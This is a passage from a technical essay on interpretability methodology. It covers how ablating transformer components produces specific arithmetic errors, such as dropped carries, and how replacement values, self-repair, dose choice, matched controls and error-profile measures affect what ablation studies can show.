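| Hundreds | 0.14 (0.86) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.14 (0.86) | 0.01 (0.99) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both, in a chain | 0.12 (0.88) | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For sums with a carry due in both columns, the accuracy of the tens digit (position 8 in the model's sequence) fell to 0.01, and adding one to the model's digit raised it to 0.99. If the wrong digits had been spread evenly over the nine possible values, adding one would have corrected only about 11% of them. Adding one makes any correct digit wrong, so no digit is counted as correct in both accuracies. The two accuracies sum to 1.00 wherever a carry was due, so errors of any other size were too rare to show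 up at two decimal places.

The results on sums without carries matter just as much, because they rule out the rival account in which damage lowers every digit by one. On these sums, the ablated model still got 90% of hundreds digits, 95% of tens digits and 96% of units digits right. The match with the prediction is not perfect, however. The errors on these sums were digits that were one too high, which a missing carry does not explain. And when the hundreds column was due a carry, it still received one 12% to 14% of the time. The rest of the network evidently adds a one occasionally without the MLP, whether or not a carry is due.

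The missing carry follows from the four steps without adjustment, though Kruthoff does not present it as a prediction written down before the ablation. In an appendix, Kruthoff also derives it by comparison with an electronic full adder, which adds two binary digits in one stage and combines the result with the incoming carry in another. The final MLP is likened to the gate that combines them. Removing the MLP is like wiring the first stage's result straight to the output, so the incoming carry has no effect.

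The result held in some other models, but showing it in others took more than zeroing the whole MLP. In one model trained on four-digit sums, zeroing the whole MLP reduced accuracy to 0 wherever a carry was needed, and adding 1 to the predicted digit raised it to 1. When Kruthoff enlarged the MLP from 128 neurons to 1,024, zeroing all of it harmed every class of sum in most runs. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, zeroing the whole layer gave a clean result in only one of six runs.

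In such cases Kruthoff ablated only part of the layer, often the neurons that were more active on sums with a carry than on sums without. Ablating about 86 neurons in the main model gave a cleaner result than before. The model got every sum without a carry right and every sum with a carry wrong, and adding one to the wrong answers corrected them all. Selecting neurons this way makes it unsurprising that sums with carries suffered most, but it does not explain why the answers were exactly one too low.

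A three-layer model was a partial exception. Without its final MLP, it dropped most carries, as predicted, but on chains like 347 + 258 it still got the tens digit right 99% of the time, writing 0 instead of the predicted 9. Some other part of the model must have handled carries into columns whose digits sum to nine. The average accuracy on sums with carries would not have revealed this.

### Removing the part that decides where carries go

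Ablating the decision head had nearly the opposite effect. The model still added every carry that was due, with an accuracy of 1.00. Where no carry was due in the tens or hundreds, the digit was either right or one too high. Without this head, 312 + 245 might come out as 557, which is correct, or as 567, 657 or 667. Predicting that answers would be too low because the head "handles carrying" would therefore have got the direction of the error wrong.

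The contrast also strengthens the result for the MLP. The decision head is in the same layer and is involved in the same operation, but ablating it did not produce digits that were one too low. That error is therefore not just a general effect of damaging these models. The comparison does not replace a matched control, though, because a single head and a whole MLP are different kinds of component.

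The result for the decision head is weaker in one respect, because accuracy on the digits where the ablated model was unsure varied by about 0.38 between runs. With that much variation, an average near one half suggests that some models added the unneeded carry to most sums and others to few, rather than each adding it about half the time. A researcher could reasonably predict the direction of the error in a seventh model, but not how often it would occur. Kruthoff compares the ablated model to a full adder with a leaky gate, which sometimes outputs a one when neither input is a one. This comparison describes the errors well, but it does not explain why the gate would produce extra ones instead of dropping them.

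### A rise in loss without a named error

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a smaller model with one layer and three attention heads, trained to add five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it must produce the leading digits before it has worked through the units. They proposed that it computes each middle digit of the answer from three pieces of information. The third head adds the two digits in the column. The second checks whether the next column to the right sums to nine, or to ten or more. The first checks whether the column beyond that one produces a carry. The MLP then looks up the right digit for the combination, though they did not test this step experimentally.

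Quirke and Barez tested what each head does by replacing its output with its average and measuring the loss on sums without carries. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right digit, so lower is better. It rose from 0.05 to 0.08 without the first or second head, and to 3.7 without the third. They concluded that the third head does the plain digit addition. Sample results in an appendix have different values but the same pattern, since replacing one head gives a loss of 4.7 and replacing either of the other two gives at most 0.06.

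This is good evidence of a selective deficit. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the right digit, and a loss of 3.7 to about 2.5%. A model that gave all ten digits an equal chance would have a loss of about 2.3. Without the third head, the model did worse than that, so it must have put much of its probability on particular wrong digits. Those digits could have shown what remained of the computation, but the average loss does not record them, because it depends only on the probability of the right digit.

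Quirke and Barez came closer in another experiment by ablating all the heads at one token position at a time and recording which digits of the answer were wrong. At one position, 97 of the wrong answers had an error only in the ten-thousands digit, while the next most common pattern occurred 7 times. These counts locate the error precisely, but they still don't show whether the digit was one too low or wrong in some other way. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) used a similar approach for multiplication, scoring ablated heads by the rise in loss on each subtask.

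The proposed algorithm is detailed enough to supply the missing predictions. Suppose that when a head is removed, the MLP treats its information as "no carry, and no nine". Without the second head, the model should answer 552 to 347 + 215 and 595 to 347 + 258. Without the first head, it should still get 347 + 215 right but answer 505 to 347 + 258, because only the hundreds digit there depends on a carry from two columns away. The two heads, whose removal had the same small effect on sums without carries, should therefore cause clearly different mistakes on sums with them. Replacing a head's output with its average may not make the MLP read it as "no carry, and no nine", so a researcher would have to choose the replacement value with care.

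Quirke and Barez predicted one failure of the intact model from its algorithm. Since the model computes each digit using columns no more than two places to its right, it should fail when a carry has to travel further, as in 445 + 555, and they found that the loss on such sums was high. Their published pseudocode also implies a specific wrong answer to this sum, 0 instead of 1,000. Followed by hand, it gives the last three digits correctly as 000, but the carry never reaches the thousands.

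### Carry errors in larger models

These are early results on tiny networks that could only add. Larger language models are harder to study this way, partly because they make carrying mistakes even when intact, so a dropped carry after an ablation is not in itself a signature. Kruthoff found that on four-digit sums, such mistakes made up 64% of the intact Llemma 7B's errors and 74% of the intact Zephyr 7B's. Ablating an important pair of heads lowered Llemma's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.30 and Zephyr's from 0.85 to about 0.34, but Kruthoff did not report which wrong answers the ablated models gave.

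In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) examined the usual errors of leading models from 2025. They asked each model for 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits, and derived two kinds of mistake from the steps of long addition. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high beside a column that sums to 9, or one too low beside a column that sums to 10. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, shifting 555555 one place left before adding 123456 gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random answer would meet this criterion about 0.002% of the time.

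Misalignments and close carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's were close carry errors, and most of the other two models' were misalignments. Bie and colleagues did not ablate anything, so this evidence is only behavioural, but it provides a baseline from which a carry signature in a large model would have to differ. Close carry errors occurred largely at random, as if the model had a fixed chance of failing at each borderline column. An ablation that removed the part that adds carries should instead make the model fail at nearly every column that is due a carry.

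Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a geometric explanation of why the errors gather at borderline columns. They studied the open model Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, rather than representing a carry only as present or absent. A column's carry potential is the total of all the columns to its right, scaled so that 1 is one carry. In 347 + 215 the units sum to 12, so the carry potential for the tens column is 1.2. The correct carry is the whole-number part, here 1.

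The model's estimate is slightly noisy, so it can fall on the wrong side of a whole number. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the fractional part of the carry potential is δ, the probability of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers lost carries and the second covers undue ones. Wen and colleagues fitted σ at about 0.05, and the resulting curve explained about 80% of the variation in error rates. The noise grew to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five.

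If we apply the formula to two-number sums with an illustrative σ of 0.05, 345 + 215 has a 50% chance of losing its carry, because its units sum to exactly 10. The chance of an undue carry in 344 + 215, whose units sum to 9, is about 2%, and the chance of an error in 347 + 215 is only about 0.003%. A network that never adds the carry would get this last sum wrong, but this kind of noise would almost never affect it. A researcher who ablates a component in a large model could therefore use such sums to tell a missing carry from a noisier estimate, even though both produce digits that are one too low.

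Wen and colleagues also have evidence that the column sum is usually correct even when the model's answer is wrong. In a test where half of the model's answers were wrong, a probe trained on the final layer recovered the exact sum of the column's digits, out of 28 possible values, 89% of the time. In something close to a correction test, they then combined the column sum from a probe with the true carry, which gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the model's own answers. Combining the true column sum with a carry estimated by a probe gave only 90.5%. The carry therefore seems to be less reliable than the column sum, although a minority of errors came from the column sum and did not follow the same pattern.

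Wen and colleagues could also change the answer by pushing the model's final-layer state along the direction that separates one carry value from the next. In the examples they report, borderline cases switched digit after a smaller push than stable ones, as their account predicts. But they say they have not located the circuit that does the computation. Their account may also be specific to addition, since *Close enough?* (2026) found that errors in multiplication did not cluster at the same thresholds. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a more general cause, in which attention to irrelevant tokens introduces small errors that build up over a long calculation.

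Assigning a step to a component is harder in these models too. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the groups were large and spread over many layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looked for the source of sign errors that larger models make in mathematics. Ablating one promising attention head corrected none of 147 wrong signs in determinant calculations.

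*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) silenced all but 28 neurons in one MLP layer of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. This deficit was also selective, since most of the errors were on larger numbers, which suggested that the set of 28 lacked some neurons needed to represent large values.

A failure to find the predicted error is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) intervened on a set of directions that seemed to encode the carry, and the results did not support a simple causal role for them. The paper notes that the network may still encode the carry elsewhere.

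## Choosing an ablation that isolates the missing function

The later layers of a network still need an input after an ablation, so the researcher has to replace the missing output with something. The model's errors after the ablation depend partly on the replacement.

Let h(x) be a component's normal output on input x, M(x) the network's normal prediction, and M(x, a) its prediction when the value a replaces h(x). The main methods differ only in their choice of a.

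| Method | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average of h(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | What happens if its output no longer varies with the input? |
| Resample | h(x′) for one input x′ drawn at random | What happens if its output belongs to another input? |
| Counterfactual | h(x′) for a partner x′ that differs from x in one relevant detail | What happens if its output is wrong about that detail only? |
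| Optimal | The constant that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)), where L measures how far apart two predictions are | How well can the rest of the network do without information from the component? |

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value. If a head's output is usually near 10, later layers may rely on that 10 as a fixed offset, and a zero is then as abnormal as a 20. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

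Wang and his co-authors used mean ablation instead, which removes only the information that varies across the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over such sentences would still preserve the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, which removed the information about repetition but kept the information about grammar.

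### When the replacement supplies the mistake

In an invented network that adds two-digit numbers, one component sends a later layer the sum of the two tens digits, minus 5. The later layer adds the 5 back, adds any carry and writes the tens digit of the answer. The table shows the network's answers when different values replace the component's output.

| Value sent to the later layer | 41+32 | 47+25 | 23+35 |
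|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output (2, 1 and 0) | 73 | 72 | 58 |
| Zero | 53 | 62 | 58 |
| Mean of the three normal outputs (1) | 63 | 72 | 68 |
| Output on another sum, 12+24 (−2) | 33 | 42 | 38 |

The later layer treats a zero as a tens-digit sum of 5, so 47+25 comes out exactly ten too low, as if the carry were missing, although the carry still works. The resampled value makes the network use the tens digits of 12+24. All of these errors are regular, but their size depends on the replacement value, which a researcher could not learn from zero ablation alone.

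Setting a component's output to zero is easier to justify when the component is at the end of the network, like the final MLP that Kruthoff removed. Only the read-out follows that MLP, so a zero output adds nothing to the scores. When the component is earlier in the network, a later layer may process the zero as if it carried specific information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training. In the paper's example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss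 of log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the component's information about the current input. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage cannot come from missing information. The damage from resampling is an average over many constants, so it cannot be less than the damage from the best single constant. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of optimal ablation, which uses this best constant, comes from spoofing.

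The methods were compared on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage from these three usual methods came from the value put in the component's place. Counterfactual ablation did much better, since optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage at the median, but counterfactual ablation requires constructing a suitable partner for every input.

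Optimal ablation also has limits, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component always outputs a strong and exact signal, no constant is neutral. In the invented adder, for example, every constant represents some pair of tens digits. The optimised constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact network did not rely on.

Optimal ablation can weaken the error a researcher is looking for, because it selects the constant that keeps predictions closest to normal. A network that has lost the information about whether a carry is due should divide its probability between 7 and 6 for the tens digit of 47+25. If 7 remains slightly more probable, the top answer is still correct. It therefore helps to record the probabilities as well as the answers, and to use optimal ablation mainly as a check on an error found with another method.

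### Off-distribution activations

Off-distribution activations, the unfamiliar states that spoofing can cause, are hard to avoid. Li and Janson point out that the values of a network's components nearly determine one another, so changing one while keeping the rest almost always creates a combination that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three popular ways of editing activations, and each produced states that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

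The software library *reward-lens* (2026) offers a test for such states. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a replacement a by its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which measures how far a lies from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction. By default the library flags distances above 2. However, ordinary activations with d dimensions typically lie about √d from their mean, so it is safer to set the threshold from normal runs of the network. The test also has a blind spot, because the mean is always at distance zero. If a component sends +1 for a carry and −1 for no carry, its mean may be close to 0, a value it never sends, and yet the test would pass it.

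### Self-repair and the backup's mistakes

Even a well-chosen replacement may produce no error, because later components can compensate within the same run. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. Then

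self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the IOI task, three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. When Wang and his co-authors ablated all three, Mary's lead over John, measured in logits, fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a larger drop on the same circuit, 0.28 from a lead of 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

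McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

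Self-repair can easily hide an error signature. A researcher who removed the name movers and looked only at the answers would see "Mary" nearly every time and might conclude that the heads did nothing.

Backup heads can also replace the expected error with one typical of themselves. Of the eight backups, four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both, and one favours John. If the last three did most of the compensating, the network might often answer "John", and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the missing heads had been keeping John out rather than copying Mary. This did not happen on average in GPT-2 small, where Mary stayed well ahead. But Wang and colleagues did get the network to prefer John by feeding false signals to a different group of heads, so the answer "John" would not identify the name movers.

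The amount of repair varies greatly between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, on the IOI task. They removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead. In the smallest model (410 million parameters), the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the largest (12 billion), about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. An error signature may therefore be easy to see in a larger model even when repair hides it in a small one.

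Gupta and his co-authors also prevented much of the repair by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. In a separate test on the smallest model, they removed a contribution of about 0.80 logits. The right name's lead rose by 0.07 when the other heads could respond and fell by 0.73 when they could not. Holding heads fixed is a useful way to uncover a hidden error, but it is also an intervention, and in the 12-billion-parameter model it made the lead fall by more than the contribution removed.

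Some repair comes from layer normalisation, which in most transformers divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the read-out. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division makes everything left in it count for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend either holding the scaling factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the stream's size the most. They also found that repair of the same head varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. An error may therefore appear on some inputs and not on others for reasons unrelated to the head's function.

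Researchers disagree about what the compensating components were doing beforehand. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the main signal and oppose it less when it weakens. They examined 81 small units, such as single neurons, in four models that were judging statements true or false. When the researchers altered the main signal, the contributions of 68 units changed steadily, and 52 of these opposed the signal. But they had chosen units with readable links to words about truth, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

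The two accounts imply different error signatures. If a component stops opposing an answer, that answer regains some of the support the component had been subtracting, so the expected error becomes weaker or rarer. A backup component that works out the answer in its own way can introduce new errors.

### Neurons, heads, layers and subspaces

Ablating too small a unit may leave a working backup in place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. This never abolished the ability to continue repeated text, and it removed as little as 3.6% of the benefit in GPT-2 large. The appropriate unit can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how a tiny Pythia model handles ambiguous words. Early in training, ablating two heads together did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating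 one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

Ablating a whole layer removes more of the backup components but may disturb several functions at once. McGrath and colleagues thought layers were probably too coarse for this reason. Smaller ablations don't always give cleaner results. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair just as noisy with single heads as with whole layers, though they had hoped for a cleaner response. But removing the 86 neurons in Kruthoff's study left a purer carry error than removing the whole MLP.

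The smallest option is a subspace, meaning one or a few directions within a component's output. It suits a hypothesis about a single variable, such as the carry, but changing a subspace can alter the answer through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute in which one group of researchers showed that this can happen and another questioned how often it does in practice.

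If the hypothesis names a head, the researcher can start with that head and then search for its backups. Gong and colleagues measure how much damage removing each of the other heads causes, first in the intact network and then with the main heads already removed. Backups are the heads whose removal causes much more damage the second time. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing the main heads and their backups together may then reveal the error that self-repair had hidden.

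### Choosing a dose

An ablation can also be partial. If r is the replacement value, the researcher can set the component's output to

a = h(x) + k(r − h(x)),

where k is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the network intact, 1 is a full replacement, and anything above 1 overshoots. The number of components removed is another kind of dose, as in Feucht and colleagues' choice of 32 heads or the lesion severities in the aphasia studies.

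Ahmad and colleagues argue that the usual ablations give doses that the researcher didn't choose. They measure dose on a scale set by a neuron's outputs on a true statement and on a matching false one. If the outputs are 3 and 1, the midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth, so they assign it a dose of 0, with the true statement at +1 and the false one at −1. Replacing the output with zero then gives a dose of −2. The later layers receive the signal for "false" at twice its normal strength, although the researcher meant to remove the signal. If the outputs on another pair are 3 and 2, the same replacement gives a dose of −5.

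The ablation must be strong enough to produce errors to study, but not so strong that it makes all outputs alike. A hypothetical test of several ablation strengths on 200 sums, half of which need a carry, illustrates both problems.

| Dose k | Wrong answers | Answers ten too low | Times the most common answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 5 |
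| 1 | 101 | 92 | 6 |
| 3 | 197 | 4 | 188 |

At a dose of 0.25, there is almost nothing to interpret. At a dose of 3, the network gives the same answer to 188 of the 200 sums, so the errors reflect that answer rather than the missing function. The predicted error dominates at both 0.5 and 1, which is more convincing than a pattern at a single dose.

Running a sweep of ablation doses and reporting the one with the most striking errors raises the chance of a false signature. If an uninformative ablation had a 5% chance of producing an apparent signature at each of five doses, and the doses were independent, the chance of at least one apparent signature would be about 23%.

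1. Write down the predicted wrong answers, the replacement value and the full list of doses.
2. Divide the inputs into an exploratory set and a held-out set.
3. Run every dose on the exploratory set, recording only how many answers are wrong and how often the most common answer appears.
4. Choose the dose by a rule fixed in advance. For example, take the smallest dose that makes at least 30 answers wrong while no single answer exceeds 10% of outputs. In the table, this rule selects 0.5.
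5. Apply that dose unchanged to the held-out set and count the predicted errors there. Report the results at the other doses too.

The rule does not depend on which wrong answers the network gave, so it cannot bias the choice of ablation towards the predicted ones. Gupta and colleagues followed a similar plan. They chose target sizes for the contribution to be removed, worked out the necessary ablations on 1,000 prompts and froze them before testing on 2,000 new prompts. Where removing whole heads missed a target by more than 10%, they scaled down the last head's output until the ablation met the target.

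When the strength of an ablation is set by how many components it removes, the choice of components matters too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablated four, six or all eight heads in a layer and drew three random subsets for each size. Comparing different subsets of the same size (four or six heads) can show whether an effect depends on which heads are missing or only on how many.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by how probable a chosen target output became when each was removed, then added heads to the lesion until that probability exceeded 0.5. Because the search continued until the target output became likely, that output is not evidence of what the heads do. The lesions for different targets also shared many heads, which we would expect if removing those heads disturbed the model in general.

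### Matched controls

No single control is enough, because each matches the ablation in a different respect.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Replace the component's output with its own normal output | The software causes the error |
| Ablate random components of the same type, number and depth | Any ablation of this kind at this depth causes the error |
| Ablate other components at a dose that lowers accuracy equally | Any equally severe damage causes the error |

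Ablating random components of the same type and number often does very little harm, which makes it a weak control for the kind of error. In one Pythia model, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated a group of 443 heads involved in continuing repeated text, which removed 97.1% of the benefit from repetition. Ablating 443 heads from the rest of the model removed only 2.9%. The difference shows that the group matters, but the second ablation would produce few wrong answers to compare with those from the first.

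Matching for depth was even harder in this model. The group included more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no non-overlapping set could match its count in every layer. Ablating the best available control destroyed 90.5% of the benefit, but that control shared 222 heads with the group, so the result could not show what depth alone contributes. A smaller target avoids this problem. *Start Making Sense(s)* could use as its control other heads in the same layer that lacked the attention pattern under study.

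Finding controls matched on accuracy loss requires a search. Gong and colleagues examined 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that came closest to the three name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the output and depth. When they removed the name movers, their method ranked the known backups above other heads about 94% of the time. When they removed the matched sets, it did so only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of those particular heads and not just to the severity of the damage. The same design would work for wrong answers, with the share of predicted errors as the score.

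The number of control sets limits how strong the result can be. If the chosen component were no different from 16 matched sets, it would still have the highest share of predicted errors one time in 17, or about 6%. Bringing that down to 5% takes at least 19 sets.

A comparison between an ablation and its control can be unfair even if overall accuracy is equal. For example, the ablation might cause 50 errors, all on sums that need a carry, while the control causes 50 errors on sums that don't. Only the ablation's errors could then be dropped carries. Controls should therefore match the ablation's number of errors on sums that need a carry, as well as its total number of errors. If the controls get as many of those sums wrong but their answers are not ten too low, the difficulty of the sums cannot explain the signature.

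## Measuring the pattern of errors

After choosing the ablation and its controls, the researcher has to record the wrong answers in a way that helps distinguish between rival explanations.

### Records of wrong answers

The most complete record of the errors is a confusion matrix, which has a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer the network gave. Each cell shows how many times that pair occurred. In this invented example, a researcher ablates component A and then component B, each time testing the network on 90 sums that need a carry.

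| Right tens digit | Without A: times it answered 5, 6, 7, 8 | Without B: times it answered 5, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 0, 0 |
| 7 | 0, 28, 2, 0 | 0, 28, 2, 0 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 28, 2 | 0, 28, 0, 2 |

Without A, the network's answer is usually one too low, whatever the right digit is, while without B it is nearly always 6. The rows for 7 are identical because both errors give 6, so only the other rows distinguish the two patterns.

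A confusion matrix becomes unwieldy when there are many possible answers. For whole numbers from 0 to 520, it would have more than 270,000 cells. A histogram of signed error, which counts how often the answer minus the right answer takes each value, is much more compact, but it does not show which digits are wrong. If the network answers 595 instead of 605, the error is −10, but the hundreds and tens digits are both wrong. The tens digit has gone from 0 to 9, which looks like an error of +9 unless the researcher treats 9 and 0 as neighbours. A histogram for each digit is therefore useful alongside the one for the whole answer.

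Error rates by input class show where the errors fall. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that large language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, or heuristics, held in separate MLP neurons. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For each type of heuristic, the researchers zeroed the neurons and tested 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and for most heuristics it fell further on the prompts that fitted. In a second test, ablating neurons from heuristics that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number from heuristics that did not apply.

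These deficits are selective, but the heuristics are also specific enough to predict which wrong answers the model should give. The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. Removing the neurons for the range 150 to 180 should make errors outside that range, such as 138 or 198, more common, and removing the neurons that respond to even numbers should make odd answers more common. A histogram of the wrong answers could show whether both predictions hold.

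When an explanation predicts a particular error on a particular kind of input, it helps to record the error and the input together. In their study of intact models, Bie and colleagues found the leftmost wrong digit in each wrong sum and plotted its error against the sum of the next column to the right. The two combinations that count as close carry errors were much more common than any other. A histogram of the digit errors alone would have shown many errors of one in each direction, but not that they were concentrated at borderline carries.

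Sorting errors into named types requires rules for ambiguous cases. Bie and colleagues checked each wrong answer first for being a runaway answer (at least 50% longer than the right one), then for misalignment, and then for a close carry error. The order made little difference, because only 543 answers fitted both of the last two types, while 8,081 fitted misalignment alone and 9,347 fitted close carry alone. Sorting also requires a category for errors that fit no type, because without one every error would seem to support some explanation.

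### Shifts in logits

An ablation can move a network towards the predicted mistake without producing a single wrong answer. The quantity to record is then the right answer's lead over the predicted wrong one:

lead = logit of the right answer − logit of the predicted wrong answer.

Suppose that for 47 + 25 the right answer, 72, leads 62, the answer without the carry, by six logits before the ablation and by two afterwards. Its leads over 71, 73 and 82 stay at about six. The network still answers 72, but its scores have shifted specifically towards the error of dropping the carry. If all four leads had shrunk to two, the ablation would only have made the network less certain.

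*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* measured the written sign's lead in logits because the sign itself hardly ever changed. Removing any single attention head lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits. Removing the chosen late MLP layers together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of five models, more than removing any of 40 matched random sets of five layers. Counting changed signs would have missed the smaller of these effects.

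The right answer's logit can be misleading on its own. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that replacing some of GPT-J's neurons with their averages raised the right answer's logit on average but did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that the ablation raised the logit a great deal on some prompts and not at all on others. A logit can also rise while rival logits rise more, and the network's choice depends only on the differences between them. Recording the right answer's logit minus its highest rival's for every input, instead of an average logit, guards against both problems.

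### Separating the shape of a profile from its amount

A network with 200 errors and one with 20 can fail in the same way, so their raw counts are hard to compare. If cᵢ is the number of errors of type i and N is the total number of errors, the shape of the profile is the set of shares

pᵢ = cᵢ / N.

The total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is a simple measure of the difference between two shapes p and q. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two networks have no type of error in common. In this invented example, an ablation and its matched control cause the same number of errors.

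| Network | Errors | One too low | One too high | Other | Distance from the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated | 200 | 90% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Intact | 20 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Matched control | 200 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.6 |

The distances are estimates, and 20 errors are too few to measure the shape of their distribution precisely. The researcher can find out how large a distance chance alone could produce by pooling the errors of two networks, randomly reassigning them to the networks many times and recalculating the distance each time. Near-copies of the same sum should stay together in each reassignment. Leaving out inputs that the intact network got wrong also helps, because errors that predate the ablation dilute the ones it caused.

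The amount of damage can easily dominate a comparison of error profiles. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged a 13-billion-parameter picture-naming model in 4,840 ways. They varied which of 40 layers they disturbed, what fraction of its units they altered and how much noise they added. They then trained a second network to infer the damage from the model's responses. It recovered the fraction of altered units fairly well, explaining 57% of the variation, but it identified the exact layer only 14.8% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. It came within five layers 77.6% of the time, against 27.5% by chance.

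To check these estimates, Yang and colleagues applied the inferred damage to a fresh copy of the model and compared the two profiles. About 80% of the pairs were very similar. This share fell to 62.8% when they chose the layer at random but kept the inferred amounts of damage, and to 42.4% when they kept the inferred layer but used average amounts. They concluded that the pattern of errors reflects the amount of damage more than its location.

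That conclusion depends partly on the measure. The study's profiles had seven categories, including "correct". Suppose one lesion leaves 90% of names correct and makes the other 10% related in meaning, while another leaves 90% correct and makes the other 10% unrelated. The cosine similarity of these profiles is 0.988 and their correlation is 0.985, so they would pass the study's thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90, even though the two lesions share no type of error. Comparing only the wrong answers would give a similarity of zero. Also, 440 of the 4,840 settings altered 0% of the units, and no method could recover the layer from those. The study is still a useful warning that whole-layer damage at different depths can have similar effects, but location might affect the pattern of errors more than the study's figures indicate.

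### Numbers as sums of waves

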